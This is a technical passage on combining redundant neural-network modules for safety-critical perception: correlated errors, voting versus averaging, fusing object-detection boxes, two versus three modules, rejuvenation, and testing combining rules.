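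Dependence between the modules therefore removes much of the difference between the rules. If the logit differences in the first example have a correlation of 0.6 and no module is corrupted, voting errs on 12.9% of inputs and averaging on 12.1%, compared with 15.9% for a single module. The two rules differ by less than one percentage point, while the correlation almost triples the error rate of averaging.

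### Estimating the shared-error rate

The simplest way to estimate how often two modules err together is to run both on the same labelled test inputs and count the shared errors. Doran and Reif's published totals for their digit classifiers A and C are enough to reconstruct the full table of counts for their 10,000 images.

| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,823 | 135 |
| A wrong | 17 | 25 |

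Both networks were wrong on 25 images (0.25%), 37 times as many as independent errors would have produced. A comparator would catch the six cases in which they predicted different wrong digits, but not the 19 in which they predicted the same one.

Researchers often summarise such a table with the correlation ρ between the two modules' errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the modules always err together. Gottschalk and colleagues give the link to the shared-error rate, where e₁ and e₂ are the modules' error rates:

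shared-error rate = ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)) + e₁e₂

Solving this for A and C gives a correlation of only ρ = 0.30, even though C was wrong on 25 of A's 42 errors (60%). C errs so much more often than A that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.51 even if C had been wrong on all 42. When error rates are unequal, the share of the better module's errors that the other also makes is easier to interpret than the correlation.

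If both modules have the same small error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is roughly ρe + e². At e = 1%, independent modules are both wrong on 0.01% of inputs. A correlation of 0.01 doubles that to 0.02%, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.6%, so the second module is right on fewer than half of the inputs that the first gets wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This measure suits a system with two modules because it is the share of faulty cases that a comparator would miss. For A and C it is 19 out of 177, or 11%. For A and the nearly identical network B it is 21 out of 67, or 31%. But a comparator would miss only two fewer errors with A and C than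 with A and B, so the lower share doesn't mean that A and C are a much safer pair.

Shared errors are rare in good systems, so estimates of their rate are often uncertain. If a test finds 25 shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true average count is about 16 to 37. If a test on N independent inputs finds none, their rate is below about 3/N at the same confidence. Finding none in 10,000 images therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.03%.

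Gottschalk and colleagues studied independence because it would greatly reduce the data needed for testing. They estimated that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception system is safe enough. If the system contained two independent networks and failed only when both did, testing each separately would reduce this to about 52 million. If the networks' errors had a correlation of 0.01, it would take 36.9 billion. They also calculated that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

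### What different data, architectures and inputs achieve

The Wuppertal group measured error correlations for pairs of networks that differed in their training images, architecture or initialization method. They tested the pairs on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their figures and the formula above give the rates at which both networks were wrong.

| | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
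|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, nothing different | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters, all three different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, nothing different | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Photographs, all three different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Even the most diverse pairs had correlations close to 0.6. Almost all of the reduction in correlation came from using different training images, while changing only the architecture or the initialisation had hardly any effect. But the networks trained on different images were also less accurate. On letters, the lower accuracy cancelled the benefit of the lower correlation, and on photographs the more diverse pair was wrong together more often. Choosing modules by their correlation alone could therefore make a system less safe.

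The result for architecture is narrow because the two networks differed by only one convolutional layer. Doran and Reif's A and C differ much more, since one is convolutional and the other fully connected, but C still shared most of A's errors. Neither experiment covers very different designs trained on large datasets.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how concentrated the networks' probabilities were. For the most diverse pair on letters, the error correlation was at least 0.98 in the four most confident groups and 0.27 in the least confident. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Badly written or mislabelled letters may be part of the reason, since they count as errors for every network. Whatever the cause, disagreement mainly identifies inputs on which the networks already had low confidence,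 and does little to catch confident mistakes.

Training can make networks less likely to err together. The researchers added a penalty that grew when one network assigned a high probability to the other's wrong answer. With a moderate penalty, the correlation on letters fell to about 0.5 and the accuracy of the summed probabilities rose from about 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A much stronger penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but also lowered the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

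Different inputs reduced the correlation most. When each of the five networks received the digit rotated to a different angle, the average correlation was 0.24, and at least one network was right on 97% of the digits. Single networks were right on about 75%, and a typical pair was wrong together on about 11%, compared with 6% if their errors had been independent. This supports giving modules different sensors, but rotated digits are a poor substitute for camera and radar data in fog. Gottschalk and colleagues left open whether real sensors would work as well.

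### Voting among language models

Voting needs only each language model's answer, while averaging needs its probability for every option, so most of the evidence on combining different language models concerns voting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using the models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards.

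| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Such agreement removes much of the benefit of having many classes. If two wrong modules agreed 42% of the time, the rate of wrong majorities in the earlier ten-class example would rise from 0.33% to about 1.2%, even if the modules still erred independently.

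Using different suppliers helps only a little. On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while expected agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer.

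One pair of models on Helm shows why a designer should measure agreement instead of inferring it from the suppliers' names. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers as the marking key, the key overrated less accurate models because it marked shared wrong answers as correct.

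*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 language models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though a designer choosing a model in advance might have picked a worse one. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a vote among 15 reasonably accurate models would have been almost perfect. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote failed even though at least one model had the right answer.

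## Combining object detections

A classifier gives one label per image, so the outputs to compare are obvious. An object detector returns any number of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. One module may list a car and two pedestrians, while another lists three pedestrians and no car, and the pedestrians may be in a different order. Before the system can average or vote, it has to work out which boxes show the same object. Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, point out that plain averaging is enough for classification, whereas merging boxes poorly can make a detector much less accurate and its uncertainty estimates unreliable.

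### Which boxes show the same object

The usual test is that two boxes have the same class and an intersection over union above some threshold. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction s of their width, their intersection over union is

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

*Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* (Casado-García and Heras) uses an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5, which allows a sideways shift of up to a third of the box's width. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.8, which allows a ninth. A ninth is 11 pixels for a car 100 pixels wide but only 2 for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, so a strict threshold makes healthy modules disagree mostly about small objects.

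A loose overlap threshold can merge neighbouring objects, even within a single detector. Detectors usually propose several boxes for each object and remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box and deletes any other whose overlap with it exceeds the threshold. *Weighted Boxes Fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) gives the example of horses racing side by side, where a threshold of 0.5 would leave one box for several horses.

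With three modules, the matches can also conflict. Suppose three boxes, each 100 pixels wide, have their left edges at 0, 25 and 50 pixels. The intersection over union is 0.6 between the middle box and each of the others, but 0.33 between the outer two. At a threshold of 0.5, the middle box could pair with either. Casado-García and Heras require every pair in a group to meet the threshold, so two of these boxes would form a group and the third would remain on its own.

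They then count the boxes in each group without recording which module each box came from. Two boxes from one module could therefore count as a majority of three modules. NMS inside each module removes most duplicates, but it is safer to record the source of each box and count each module once.

### When a module returns no box

Suppose each module reports only objects with a confidence above 0.5, and the merged confidence must also be above 0.5. Two modules report a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.7 and the third reports nothing. If the missing box counts as zero, the average is

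(0.7 + 0.7 + 0) / 3 = 0.47

and the system drops the pedestrian, although two of the three modules saw one. A majority vote keeps the pedestrian.

Counting a missing box as zero assumes that the third module gave an object there zero probability. The detection is then kept only if the other two confidences average above 0.75, the same bound as for two-class classification. But the third module may have given the pedestrian a confidence of 0.45, just too low to report. The true average is then 0.62, and the pedestrian should be kept. A system that averages should therefore collect the low-confidence boxes too, and apply the threshold only after merging.

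With two modules, averaging this way keeps exactly the objects that both report. If only one module reports an object, the other contributes zero, so the average is at most 0.5, which is not above the threshold. If both report it, both confidences are above 0.5 and so is their average. The result differs from two-class classification, where averaging two modules meant following the more confident one, because here the first threshold has already replaced every low score with zero.

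| Confidences for one object | Average | Majority vote | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, none | 0.47, drops it | Keeps it | 0.7, keeps it |
| 0.9, 0.9, none | 0.60, keeps it | Keeps it | 0.9, keeps it |
| 0.95, none, none | 0.32, drops it | Drops it | 0.95, keeps it |
| 0.9, none | 0.45, drops it | Tie | 0.9, keeps it |

The arithmetic is the same whether the detected object is real or false. If the third row is a false pedestrian from a faulty module, averaging and voting both remove it, but Maximum, which uses the highest confidence from any module, keeps it. If the first row is a poster that two modules mistake for a person, averaging correctly removes it, but voting keeps it.

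With three modules and a threshold of 0.5 on the average confidence, averaging never keeps an object that the vote drops, because a single box can't raise the average above one third. Averaging therefore misses at least as many objects as voting and raises at most as many false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the average to one third makes the two rules identical, because two boxes with confidences above 0.5 always bring the average above one third.

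Some systems divide the sum of the scores by the number of modules that returned a box instead of by the total number of modules. The pedestrian then scores 0.7 and stays, but a false box that only one module reported also stays.

### What Maximum does to misses and false alarms

In object detection, taking the maximum is the counterpart of following the most confident module. But a module that detects nothing has no confidence score to compare with that of another module's false box, so it cannot cancel the box.

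If each module misses 10% of objects, independently of the others, Maximum misses 1% with two modules and 0.1% with three. A majority vote of three misses 2.8%. Requiring all the modules to agree misses 19% with two and 27.1% with three. The rules that miss fewer objects tend to let through more false alarms. If each module adds one false box per ten images, never in the same place as another module's, Maximum with three modules keeps three false boxes per ten images and the vote keeps none.

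Casado-García and Heras counted both kinds of error for a detector that finds stomata, the pores in leaves, in microscope images. They ran the detector on nine copies of each image, altered by colour changes, flips and rotations, and compared three combination rules on 17,839 stomata.

| Which boxes the system keeps | False boxes | Missed stomata |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, one run | 2,341 | 1,239 |
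| Found in any copy | 3,600 | 836 |
| Found in more than half of the copies | 1,551 | 1,330 |
| Found in all copies | 589 | 5,567 |

Keeping every box, as Maximum does, removed a third of the misses but increased false boxes by 54%. The majority rule removed a third of the false boxes and increased misses by 7%, which is a better trade-off unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The errors were far from independent. The original detector missed 6.9% of the stomata, so nine independent runs would almost never all miss the same one, yet 836 stomata went undetected in every copy.

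Keeping every box worked best on everyday photographs. Casado-García and Heras combined three different detectors and measured mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how well it ranks right boxes above false ones. The best single detector scored 69.8%. Keeping every box from all three scored 77.5%, compared with about 71% for a majority rule and 61% for unanimity. They explain that these detectors produced few false boxes but often missed objects that another one found. mAP also favours keeping every box, because false boxes with low confidence hardly reduce it. The designer of a car that brakes for every box above a fixed threshold should count misses and false boxes at that threshold.

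Taking the maximum protects well against a fault that erases detections, because one working module is enough to restore them, but it doesn't protect against a fault that adds them. In experiments by Qutub and colleagues, a flipped bit added more than 100 false objects to an image, and the maximum would keep all of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the system responds. Slowing gently for a false pedestrian does little harm, but emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

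### Averaging the boxes themselves

Maximum and NMS choose one module's box and discard the others. Weighted boxes fusion, which Solovyev and colleagues introduced, uses all the boxes.

1. It puts the boxes from all the modules into one list and sorts them by confidence.
2. It compares each box in turn with the fused boxes it has built so far. If the intersection over union is above a threshold, the box joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new group. In the researchers' tests with several detectors, the best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.77.
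3. After each addition, it recalculates the group's fused box.
4. When the list is finished, it lowers the confidence of any group that has fewer boxes than there are modules.

For a group of T boxes from N modules, with confidences C_1 to C_T, the final confidence and each coordinate X of the fused box are

C = (C_1 + … + C_T) / T × min(T, N) / N

X = (C_1X_1 + … + C_TX_T) / (C_1 + … + C_T)

Suppose two of three modules find a pedestrian. One puts the left edge at pixel 100 with a confidence of 0.9, and the other puts it at 104 with 0.6. The fused edge is (90 + 62.4) / 1.5 = 101.6, which is closer to the more confident module's estimate. The mean confidence is 0.75, and multiplying by 2/3 lowers it to 0.5.

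As long as no group has more boxes than there are modules, T cancels out of the first formula. The fused score is then the average confidence, with each missing box counted as zero, so scores of 0.7, 0.7 and none again give 0.47. The lower scores did no harm in Solovyev and colleagues' tests because they used mAP, which depends on the order of the confidences, not their size. A designer who adds weighted boxes fusion to a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 has to lower that threshold, or the system will drop objects that most modules detected.

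Duplicates are a problem here too. If one of three modules is broken and returns three overlapping false boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, the group has as many boxes as there are modules, so the false object keeps its full 0.9, as if all three modules had found it.

One bad box can't move the fused box far, because it has to overlap the others to join their group. Take three boxes 100 pixels wide. Two healthy modules put the left edge at 100 with a confidence of 0.6, and a faulty one puts it at 125 with a confidence of 1. Averaging the edges weighted by confidence puts the fused edge at 111.4, while taking the median of each coordinate would put it at 100. The median is therefore safer when the exact position matters.

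Solovyev and colleagues tested two versions of a detector called EfficientDet on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. By a stricter version of mAP, the two versions scored 51.3% and 52.1% alone. Combining their boxes raised the score to 52.7% with NMS and 53.4% with weighted boxes fusion. The researchers tuned each method on the same images they used for the comparison, which may slightly inflate all the combined scores.

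Weighted boxes fusion works less well on poor boxes. Replacing NMS with it on a single detector's 500 unfiltered boxes lowered the score from 49.1% to 45.3%, which the researchers attribute to the many wrong boxes with low confidence. A broken module can also produce many such boxes, so the system should limit how many it accepts from each module. Weighted boxes fusion also takes about three times as long as NMS.

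### One detector on altered images

Running three different detectors means training each one and keeping three sets of parameters in memory. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires diverse redundancy for the most critical functions. Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023) write that providing it without full duplication is an open problem for neural networks that need accelerators.

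*Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Function Efficiency* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes an approach that needs fewer resources. One detector runs two or three times, each time on a differently altered copy of the image. The alterations change the computation but should not change which objects the detector finds. This is meant to protect against the model's own mistakes as well as hardware faults. The researchers first presented the approach in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*.

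The software that accompanies the work, *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs the detector YOLOv4 with its developers' published parameters, so it needs no retraining. The user chooses from 17 image alterations, including flips, small shifts and rotations, blurring, noise and changes in brightness. One run can use the original image, and in the documentation's three-module example the other two use a mirror image and a copy shifted to the right (by 5 pixels in the sample settings). The user merges the outputs by Voting, Averaging or Maximum. The documentation does not specify what Voting does when only one of two modules reports a box, so anyone running two modules would need to check the code.

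Flips and shifts move the objects, so the software has to move the boxes back before it can match them. In a picture W pixels wide, a box of width w with its left edge at x has its left edge at W − x − w after mirroring. The formula that Casado-García and Heras print leaves out w. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a mirrored box with its left edge at 850 and a width of 50 belongs at 100. Without w it lands at 150, right beside the object and with no overlap. Every match with the mirrored copy would fail, so a developer should test this step on its own.

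The Barcelona group evaluated the design on COCO photographs that contain people or vehicles and on street scenes from KITTI, a set of images recorded from a moving car. For COCO, the software merges cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into a single vehicle class. For KITTI, it detects only cars and trucks, which it also merges. If one run labels an object "car" and another labels it "truck", the two runs therefore agree, which makes sense for a system that has to avoid both.

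To imitate a hardware fault, the software corrupts a random operation in a random layer of the network. It can do this in one module at a time or corrupt the same operation in all of them, which matters because the modules may share a chip. If the modules received identical images, they would all make the same mistake and voting could not correct it. If one module receives a mirror image, the corrupted operation that processes a car on the left in one module processes whatever is on the right in the other. Noise doesn't move the car and a 5-pixel shift barely moves it, so these alterations should protect less against such a fault than a flip does.

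Other experiments suggest that running a model on altered copies of an image corrects fewer of its mistakes than combining it with different models. Solovyev and colleagues combined EfficientDet's boxes for original and mirrored images, which raised its score from 52.1% to 52.6%, whereas adding a second version of the detector raised it to 53.4%. In Casado-García and Heras's test on photographs, using copies with changed colours raised the best detector's score from about 69% to 71%, whereas combining three different detectors gave 77.5%.

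Adding more alterations can make the results worse. On the stomata images, a majority vote left 1,551 false boxes with all nine alterations but only 1,324 with just the colour changes, and the number of misses was almost the same. On the photographs, requiring the original and two recoloured copies to agree cut every detector's score to 10% or less, probably because one of the copies almost never produced a matching box. A majority vote on the same copies did no harm. A designer should therefore measure the detector on each alteration separately before relying on a vote.

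### When the modules disagree and the car gets no boxes

Wen and colleagues put a voter for bounding boxes into a simulated car that follows another vehicle. They used three sizes of the detector YOLOv5 and made compromised versions by replacing parameters in a random layer with values between −100 and 300. The voter outputs a detection if two detectors agree on it. Otherwise it outputs nothing, and the car keeps its current speed and direction.

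| Modules | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One compromised | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one compromised | 13 of 20 |
| Two compromised | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two compromised | 12 of 20 |
| Three compromised | 8 of 10 |

Three modules tolerated one compromised module in all 20 runs, but with so few runs the true collision rate could be as high as 14%. All the runs used the same short route on one map.

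A healthy module paired with a compromised one did far worse than a healthy module alone. The pair's first collision came at about frame 65 on average, earlier than with a compromised module alone (frames 89 to 119). Wen and colleagues explain that the car starts the simulation already moving and close to the vehicle in front, so when the modules disagree and the voter abstains, the car carries on at the same speed and tends to hit that vehicle.

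A voter also outputs nothing more often if the modules have to agree on the whole list of objects rather than on each object separately. If two healthy modules match on each object with a probability of 95%, independently of the other objects, they match on all objects in a scene of ten only about 60% of the time. Voting object by object leaves only the disputed boxes undecided, and the car can slow down for those while it takes another picture.

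## Choosing two or three models and planning for the loss of one

A third module lets the system answer when the first two disagree. It also adds hardware, energy use and a part that can fail. Whether to include it depends mainly on what the system could safely do if it had only two modules and they disagreed. The designer also has to plan for a module failing, which would leave a three-module system with two.

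### What the third module costs

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a chip, DMR takes at least twice the area of a single module and TMR at least three times. A designer who can't enlarge the chip that much can give up speed instead. The paper's satellite chip for neural networks splits its arithmetic units into two halves, which either share the work or both do the same calculation. This design needed only 15% more area than an unprotected chip. Duplicating the calculation cut speed by 48% and made each result take about 2.1 times as much energy, but it reduced faulty runs by 96% in simulated fault tests.

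Tedeschi and colleagues triplicated only the controller, which is small but critical. Designers can also triplicate just part of a network. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) says full TMR needs 200% more hardware and calls it impractical for power-hungry accelerators. *ESupNNet* (2026) points out that many errors inside a network never change its output, so copying the critical layers may be enough. Like any use of identical copies, partial triplication protects only against hardware faults.

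A separately trained third model can be smaller and weaker than the other two, since adding even a 70% accurate module improved the earlier pair of 90% accurate modules. It also doesn't have to run on every input. Flad and colleagues describe processors that run two copies and start a third only after a mismatch. One of them was 33% faster than a version that always ran three, and needed 25% less logic. The output is the same as with three permanent modules, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If the first two disagree on 18% of inputs, the system averages 2.18 runs per input instead of 3.

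The drawback is that disputed inputs take two runs in a row, so a system with a deadline must allow time for both. A broken third module can also go unnoticed until the other two disagree, so it should run on some undisputed inputs as a check.

### Waiting for the slowest module

Even identical modules don't finish at the same moment. *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to build a redundant pair. One uses two separate boards with graphics processors, which run at their own speeds and send their results to a checker. The other puts both networks on one programmable chip, where they can run within a few clock cycles of each other.

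Researchers timed an object detector on 500 images, 100 times each. Two graphics boards of the same model had different patterns of running times and different outliers, and the researchers could not explain why. The checker on a two-board system therefore needs a rule for how long to wait. On the programmable chip they timed only one network, so they had not yet shown that a pair would stay synchronized. They also didn't measure accuracy or inject faults.

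*A new bitwise voting strategy for safety-critical systems with binary decisions* (Durmuş, Eriş and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for how long the voter should wait in railway control. The wait should be longer than the sum of two message times, the voter's cycle time and the slower module's cycle time. In their example this is 2 × 300 + 100 + 350 = 1,050 milliseconds. A railway signal can be delayed that long, but a car at 100 km/h travels 29 metres in that time.

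A third module running in parallel can shorten the wait, because the voter can return a result as soon as any two outputs match. If each module is late on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a pair will be missing an output on about 2% of inputs, while three modules will deliver fewer than two outputs in time on about 0.03%.

### What the third module adds

A third module breaks the tie on the 18% of inputs where the earlier pair of 90% accurate modules disagreed, and it is right on nine out of ten of them. Real modules share errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

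Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. The table compares the mAP when both detectors in a pair must agree and when a third detector is added and the majority decides.

| Pair | Both must agree | Third detector | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 44.5% | RT-DETR | 55.7% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 56.9% | RT-DETR | 57.1% |
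| RetinaNet and FCOS | 56.9% | SSD | 55.6% |

Adding a third detector helped greatly when one of the pair was weak, as SSD was, because the two stronger detectors could then outvote it. It added almost nothing to a strong pair, and a weak third detector made the result slightly worse. None of the 35 majority votes beat RetinaNet alone, which scored 58.8%. But these scores don't measure whether the system keeps working when a module breaks, which is much of the reason for having three.

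Nagao and Machida advise choosing a third detector whose correct predictions overlap least with those of each of the first two, because it is more likely to be right where they both fail. RT-DETR fits this advice. Adding it to FCOS and SSD raised the average share of cases that at least one detector gets right from 92.9% to 94.7%. But YOLOv5n overlapped less with both FCOS and SSD than YOLOv11n did, and it raised the share only to 93.7%, compared with 94.1% for YOLOv11n. A detector can have little overlap because it is often wrong, so a designer should test all three detectors together.

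### When two modules and a safe state are enough

Two modules are enough if the system can always move to a safe state and can tolerate doing so every time the modules disagree. Durmuş and colleagues' voter controls railway signals and switches, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. Both modules must agree before a signal turns green, but either can turn it red. If they disagree about one output, the voter sets only that output to its safe value, so more of the railway keeps running.

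A majority vote of three would be less safe here because two wrong modules could outvote the correct one and move a switch under a train. If errors are rare and independent, a majority of three would wrongly allow a movement about three times as often as a pair that must agree. Microchip's *System Design Approach* describes the same principle under the European railway standard EN 50129, and adds that the healthy module permanently disconnects the output if the fault persists.

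The safe value can depend on the situation. Before the railway system has reserved a route for a train, the safe answer to "is this route reserved?" is no. Afterwards it is yes, because releasing the route could let a switch move in front of the train. In the earlier driving experiment, the safe value did not depend on the situation, so the simulated car kept its speed even when close behind another vehicle.

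An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a usable output even after a fault. Flad and colleagues describe the Boeing 777's flight computer system, which has three channels, each with three computers of different designs. A car is in between because it can stop, but not instantly and not safely everywhere. It also makes decisions far more often than a railway signal. If it processes ten images a second and its two modules disagree on 1% of them, it needs its fallback about every ten seconds. Slowing down slightly may be acceptable that often, but an emergency stop is not.

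### Running with a module missing

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) set out what a voter should do as modules stop working.

| Working modules | Gives a prediction | Gives none | Wrong modules needed for a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | When at least two agree | When all three differ | Two |
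| Two | When both agree | When they differ | Two |
| One | Always | Never | One |

Losing the first module doesn't make a wrong output more likely, but the two remaining modules can tie. With the 90% accurate modules from the earlier example, coverage falls from 100% to 82%. The fallback is therefore used far more often than before the failure, and a designer should test it under that load. Losing the second module removes all protection against a wrong output. A system with a safe state should then enter it instead of following the last module. A system without one can at least limit what it does, for example by driving more slowly.

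A module that stops responding is easy to exclude, but one that keeps returning wrong outputs is more dangerous because it still has a vote. Suppose one of the three modules always predicts the same one of two equally common classes. Its vote then decides every disagreement between the healthy modules and is right half the time, so 10% of the system's predictions are wrong. Excluding the module lowers the error rate on accepted predictions to 1% and sends 18% of inputs to the fallback.

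The system has to recognise the stuck module before it can exclude it. A railway control system in Flad and colleagues' survey switches off any computer that disagrees with the others. This rule would be too strict for classifiers, because in this example even a healthy module with 90% accuracy is in the minority on 9% of inputs. The stuck module is in the minority on 41%, so a system could exclude any module that was outvoted on more than 25 of the last 100 inputs. A healthy module would almost never exceed that limit if the inputs were independent, but consecutive video frames are not, so the count should cover many different scenes.

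If the system fails to exclude bad modules, a third module may still delay a failure. In the 2024 driving experiment by Wen and colleagues, a car with one healthy and two compromised detectors crashed about as often as a car with one healthy and one compromised, but its first collision came later, at around frame 300 on average instead of frame 65. This may be because a correct detection from the healthy model could match a detection from either of two other models instead of only one.

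### Restoring modules before anyone notices a fault

The 2025 study adds rejuvenation, which means restarting a module and reloading it from a protected copy. Reactive rejuvenation restores a module that has stopped responding. Proactive rejuvenation restarts modules on a schedule, including healthy ones, because a compromised module that still responds may go undetected. Rejuvenation removes corrupted parameters and can interrupt an attack, but it doesn't correct errors the model learned in training.

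The researchers trained three networks (AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet) on photographs of German traffic signs. The networks classified 92% to 96% of 12,630 test images correctly. To simulate compromised modules, the researchers replaced some of the networks' parameters with random values, which lowered accuracy to between 75% and 77%.

The researchers estimated how often modules would be in each condition using a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places after random or fixed delays. Each token is a module, and the places are "healthy", "compromised" and "non-functional". A module takes an average of 1,523 seconds to become compromised and another 1,523 seconds to stop working. Restoring it then takes half a second. With proactive rejuvenation, a clock also restarts one randomly chosen module every 300 seconds. The researchers multiplied the share of time in each state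 by the reliability in that state and added up the results.

| | Reactive rejuvenation only | With proactive rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two modules | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three modules | 90.3% | 95.3% |

One module with scheduled restarts did better than three without them, but this result depends on how quickly modules become compromised. When that takes 25 minutes on average, a module without scheduled restarts spends about half its time compromised. The restarts would matter less if faults were rarer.

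### Why two modules scored higher than three

Two modules beat three because Wen and colleagues define reliability as the share of inputs without a wrong output, so giving no output counts as a success. Let p be a module's error rate and α the chance that a second module is wrong when the first one is. The error rates are then

two modules: αp

three modules: 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

The paper gives α as 0.444, but its reliability figures correspond to 0.37. With α = 0.37 and p = 6.29%, healthy modules give these results, assuming that modules that are wrong on the same input choose the same class.

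| | Right | Wrong | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules | 89.7% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| Three modules | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0% |

Three modules give more right answers than two, but also more wrong ones. When the first two disagree, the third supports the wrong one with probability α. By the earlier rule for ties, settling the disagreement is therefore worthwhile only if the fallback does more than 37% as much harm as an error. The fallback's harm is probably below that figure for a railway signal and well above it for an aircraft in flight.

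The published figures for three modules are also too high. The formulas for three healthy and for three compromised modules don't match the general formula above, because one term has an extra factor of p. As a result, three compromised modules score 92.7%, more than the 88.2% for two healthy modules and one compromised. The general formula gives 79.9% for three compromised modules and lowers the 90.3% in the table to about 86%. The correction therefore increases the lead of two modules over three on this measure.

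### Rejuvenation in a simulated car

The researchers also tested rejuvenation in a driving simulator, with three object detectors on eight routes. Because each run lasted only about 30 seconds, they set the detectors to become compromised after 8 seconds on average. With a restart every 3 seconds, the car had no collisions in 40 runs, compared with 33 without scheduled restarts. On one route they tried longer intervals, with five runs for each. There was one collision with restarts every 5 seconds, two with restarts every 7 seconds and three with restarts every 9 seconds.

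The difference between 0 and 33 is too large to be chance, although with 40 runs the true collision rate could still be as high as 7%. But the test made rejuvenation easier than it would be on a real road. The simulator gave compromised detectors a two-thirds chance of being picked for a restart, which requires knowing which detectors are compromised. A real system would have to infer that from disagreements among the detectors, or restart each one in turn.

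## Testing the combining rule with faults and attacks

The combining rule doesn't affect the modules' outputs, so a designer can run the modules once on the test data, store their outputs and try every rule on them. Ordinary test data rarely covers broken modules or manipulated inputs, so these need separate tests.

### Replaying one set of records

1. Choose labelled inputs that resemble those the system will receive, and that nobody used to train the modules or set a threshold.
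2. Run every module on every input. Store all its raw scores and its running time, because a label alone isn't enough to replay an average or a confidence rule.
3. Pass the records through each combining rule.
4. For each rule, tabulate the accepted error rate, the coverage, the share of inputs that end in a tie, and the accuracy within ties.
5. Make a separate table for each kind of input, such as clear and foggy images.

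Overall accuracy barely shows the difference between combining rules because the modules agree on most inputs. Doran and Reif's two similar digit classifiers disagreed on 46 of 10,000 images, and adding their scores gave the right answer on 30 of those. A rule that got 16 of them right would make almost twice as many errors on the disputed images, but overall accuracy would fall only from 99.63% to 99.49%.

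A test of two combining rules should compare them on the inputs where their outputs differ. Suppose averaging and voting differ on 40 of 10,000 inputs in a two-class task, and averaging is right on 26 of the 40. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the test would not show which is better.

### How few ties a test contains

The tie-breaking rule was right on 30 of 46 ties, or 65%. With so few ties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 77%, so the rule may be barely better than a coin toss.

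A test with no errors can also be weak evidence if it includes few ties. If a rule errs on a share e of ties, the chance of seeing no error in n independent ties is (1 − e)^n, which is close to exp(−en) when e is small. This chance falls to 5% when en is about 3, which gives the earlier 95% bound on e of about 3/n, or 6.5% for 46 ties. The bound assumes independent ties, so ten video frames of the same sign don't count as ten. Showing that a rule errs on less than 1% of ties takes about 300 independent ties without an error, or 65,000 images at the rate of ties in Doran and Reif's test.

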